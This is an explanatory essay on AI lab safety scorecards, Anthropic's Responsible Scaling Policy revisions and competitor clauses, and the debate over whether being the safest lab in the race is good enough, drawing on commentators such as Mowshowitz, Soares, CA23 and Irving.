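AI Lab Watch also seems to be dormant. In both December 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed AI Lab Watch's last update as 15 September 2025. The site's marks therefore show how the labs looked in 2025. The institute still uses Stein-Perlman's list of safety research, which runs to July 2025, and has added later work itself.

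### Do readers turn the grades into a ranking?

These scorecards do report that the leaders fall short. In 2025 another nonprofit, SaferAI, rated the risk management of 12 companies. It ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second but, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, found weak or very weak practices at all 12. Any curve may come from readers who remember only the ranking.

The headlines give only limited support to this idea. Most of the headlines on the Future of Life Institute's website about the July 2026 edition describe companies falling short or retreating from their promises. One is "The Latest AI Safety Rankings Are In. Nobody Gets an A". The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline about the December 2025 edition, *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), measured the companies against a standard. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp,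 2025) drew attention to the very poor grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in existential safety.

The institute itself has sometimes put the ranking first. The headline of its press release for the July 2025 edition, Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025), began with the change in ranking before adding that every company was still falling short. A year later, the institute's first key finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top".

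The Future of Life Institute invites comparison because competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety. It hopes to counter this by making their practices visible and comparable, which creates "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A company can blame its F on harsh grading if eight others also got an F, but that excuse is weaker if a rival got a B. Comparison also shows that a practice is feasible, because another company already follows it.

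### Have companies changed in response?

Some companies have become more cooperative. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, gave the institute's survey substantial answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. By July 2026, all of these companies except xAI were answering the survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He is not a neutral source, though, and a company can answer the survey without making its models safer.

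Whistleblower protection is a better example. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with sharing more details of its whistleblowing policy and promising to publish it soon. By July 2026 Anthropic had published it. The institute's index may have helped, since it grades companies on whether they publish these policies.

Safety frameworks have also spread, from three of the six companies graded in 2024 to five of the nine in July 2026. This is harder to credit to the index, because all six companies in the first edition had already promised to write frameworks in commitments they signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute itself links the latest frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. Nobody has a comparison group of similar ungraded labs, so any estimate of the index's effect is largely guesswork.

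Overall scores rose between December 2024 and July 2026, from 2.13 to 2.66 for Anthropic and from 1.32 to 2.28 for OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers, indicators and grade descriptions changed. In existential safety, OpenAI rose from a D- to a D+, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind ended with the same grades they started with. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if bad publicity mostly leads companies to make easy improvements. The Future of Life Institute offers companies a list of ways to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", although some items on it, such as restoring promises to pause, are harder.

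The reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Google DeepMind said in the first version of its framework that it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other measures, if a model reached its warning thresholds before safeguards were ready. In the second version, it said only that its response "may involve" a pause, and later versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the highest level of risk in its framework.

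One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from a C+ in December to a B- in July, and Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-. Changes to the panel may explain some of this, but both companies had also published more detailed frameworks, which earn higher grades under the grade descriptions. A company can therefore improve its grade even as it withdraws the promise to stop.

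## Is it enough to be the safest company in the race?

Anthropic's leaders think AI could cause a catastrophe, yet their company is among those building it fastest. They argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier. Such a company has the most capable models, so it can do safety research on them. Legislators may take its advice more seriously because it is a successful business. It can also start a race to the top, in which competitors copy its precautions and the law eventually requires them.

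Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the 2023 summit that RSPs were not meant to replace regulation but to be "a prototype for it". Christiano expected such policies to make good regulation more likely, because a written policy creates urgency about the safeguards a company still lacks and gives outsiders something definite to criticise and improve. But he didn't think this would be enough, because he expected even very good RSPs to leave some of the risk. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, but he didn't want a pause to be the only option.

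Amodei has since described how the race works in hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but worried that candidates might exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in at Anthropic.

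### What the race has achieved

Anthropic assessed its strategy in February 2026, when it released the third version of its RSP. Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, including filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies added similar filters. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice then began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

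Anthropic's example was only one of the pressures on its rivals. The British government was asking companies for scaling policies the same autumn Anthropic published its own, and OpenAI was already working on one. The filters are better evidence of a race to the top than the frameworks, because a filter changes what a model will do for a user. The laws Anthropic lists mainly get more companies to write and publish frameworks, which may still leave the risk too high.

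Anthropic had also expected that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But when its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic found that governments moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

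Anthropic's influence on law has been mixed as well. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes its head of federal affairs as saying that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei wrote the next month that a federal bill should mostly set a floor and leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed.

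### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's policy contained something close to a sufficiency standard until Version 3 dropped it in 2026. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels".

The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry needs but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay depend on what its rivals are doing:

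| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that strong argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
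| A rival has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close behind or ahead, and at least one can't make that strong argument | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others but isn't in the policy. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

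The last row may well be the one that matters. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it needs one. A company with a lead that short could hardly say that no rival would soon catch up.

In that case Anthropic may justify going ahead through what it calls marginal risk analysis, arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

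A safety plan that counts only the risk a lab adds to what its competitors already create has relative grading built into it. Suppose four labs all rely on a method with the same hidden flaw. If one lab goes ahead, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and each further lab adds one percentage point, so with all four the risk is 23%. Each lab can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the risk only to 22%, but if all four stopped, it would fall to zero. If each lab counts only its marginal contribution, together they account for four points of the risk and leave out the other 19.

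Anthropic still makes some absolute judgements. It promises to say when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. So the company itself might tell readers that its model is too dangerous and that it is going ahead anyway.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

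As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter about when it applies, since a rival must already have released something, while Anthropic's is stricter about who must agree. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In both companies the people who decide have an interest in the answer, and the standard they apply, "more protective", is a relative one.

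### The White Knight objection

Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, objected to an early form of this provision in 2023. Anthropic's first RSP allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Campos called this the "White Knight Clause". A company that sees itself as the rescuer can use such a clause to excuse scaling it had promised to stop.

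The exception has grown since then, roughly as a critic of the original clause would have predicted. The second version of the RSP no longer required an emergency or a rogue state. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In the third version, Anthropic can go ahead without an exception, and its promises to delay apply only in special circumstances.

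The companies' reply that stopping alone could leave less careful developers ahead is still serious. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) concluded that being honest about these constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. But it also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would reverse the race to the top.

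Anthropic's chief science officer said that the company would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. In April 2026, Mowshowitz replied with his old line that reality does not grade on a curve, and added that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival was no comfort. This was a little unfair, since Anthropic promises to match its rivals only when they are already safe. But unless Anthropic is well ahead, one careless rival is enough to release it from its promise to wait.

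### Best available, but good enough?

By October, Mowshowitz (2026) was making the argument more patiently. He wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, whether Anthropic is sufficient depends on how hard the problem is. If the world mainly needs developers who run their operations well and care about safety, he thinks Anthropic can probably meet that need after fixing some faults. If the problem requires much more than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

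Fairly small differences of opinion can matter here. The post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* recounts a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic about the chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. They agreed that their dispute depended on whether this chance was as high as 15%. The author thought it was, while Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5%. The author admitted that at 5%, it would be hard to say whether this danger outweighed the danger of people misusing AI.

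Mowshowitz was writing about an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the RSP change. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53, building strong biological safeguards, and delaying a model called Mythos. He conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, but said that a good fraction of the rest followed from the race to the top, a strategy he said works far better for a company at the frontier.

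Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, which helps in comparing the company with its rivals. The list is much weaker evidence that Anthropic knows how to control a superhuman system, because a company could be sincere about safety and still fail to control one.

Amodei has also asked for limits on the whole industry. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in capabilities but not for a halt to training. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, but suspects that slowing the frontier would also protect Anthropic from competition. In a second essay in November, Amodei argued that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He said the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are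 possible and letting market-like forces spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Mowshowitz welcomed much of the essay's proposed legislation but didn't share its optimism. He thinks Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing other companies into both. He considers this a poor trade-off because Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He also noted that, by Amodei's own account, a company can race to the top from second place. If so, the benefits of setting a good example don't fully justify trying to be first, although a company's influence may well fade as it falls behind.

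In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) said he had no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he thought anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". He complained that Amodei changed the subject when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

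This objection is hard to dismiss because it starts from the company's own premise. If Anthropic takes part only because it can't stop the race, it should be unusually eager to help someone else stop it. Amodei could point to the pacing essays, which call for rules that would bind Anthropic too. But Soares's test is whether the company is doing everything it can, and a few essays aren't enough to show that.

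In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By late November, Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that it was losing allies who had helped build it.

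CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy but makes some of the best points in the company's favour. According to CA23, Anthropic intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on using superintelligence for some decisive act. CA23 calls this plan deeply flawed, but grants that lasting safety is very hard to achieve and that very few other plans are fully laid out. It also grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, that Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors' practices safer, and that the strategy might even be optimal if the risk of misalignment were negligible. That last point, like Mowshowitz's condition, depends on how hard the problem is.

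### Four different decisions

People who argue about whether Anthropic is good enough are often trying to decide different things.

**Which lab to prefer** is a relative question. A business that needs an AI model has to choose from those on sale, so it only needs to know which developer is more careful. CA23's judgement that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's helps with that choice, even though it has little bearing on superintelligence. Someone can prefer a lab without thinking that it should exist.

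**Whether to work there** depends less on the lab's rank than on what the recruit would do there, who would otherwise do it, and what else the recruit could do. Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Someone could take such a job even if they thought the company's overall plan was inadequate, but they would find it harder to justify a job that only made the models more capable. Some people also set an absolute limit and won't work for any company that puts everyone's lives at serious risk. The writer Scott Alexander disagrees with those who would make that limit a general duty. In *Against SURA* (2026), he opposes the view that careful companies must stop on their own and that their employees should quit, because it includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

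To decide whether to proceed, a lab needs to judge the danger in absolute terms, then compare proceeding with what would happen if it stopped. A rival's worse safety plan matters only if stopping would give that rival more influence over what happens next. If governments can't agree on a global pause first, Alexander would prefer that careful companies coordinate a pause late in the race and use their lead for alignment research.

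The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks this framing leaves out a better option. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one lab stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. He thinks this may be easier to arrange than a promise to pause if others do, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions.

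The more a failed pause would raise the risk, the likelier success must be for a trial pause to be worthwhile. In the four-lab example, suppose a successful pause would cut the risk from 23% to 10%, while a failed one would raise it to 24% by letting a careless rival pull ahead. The pause would then be worth trying if its chance of success were above about 7%. If failure would raise the risk to 36%, the chance would have to be above 50%. So the companies' reply is strong when a short pause would do lasting damage to a careful lab's position, and weak when the lab could soon catch up. Competitor clauses don't require anyone to make this calculation.

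Legal requirements should be judged by an absolute standard. A law can bind every developer in a country, so none can argue that a domestic rival would have gone ahead anyway. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate. Amodei's second essay calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Comparing developers can still show legislators which precautions are feasible, but the best current practice may be too weak to serve as the legal minimum.

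Foreign developers remain a problem for any national law. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this.
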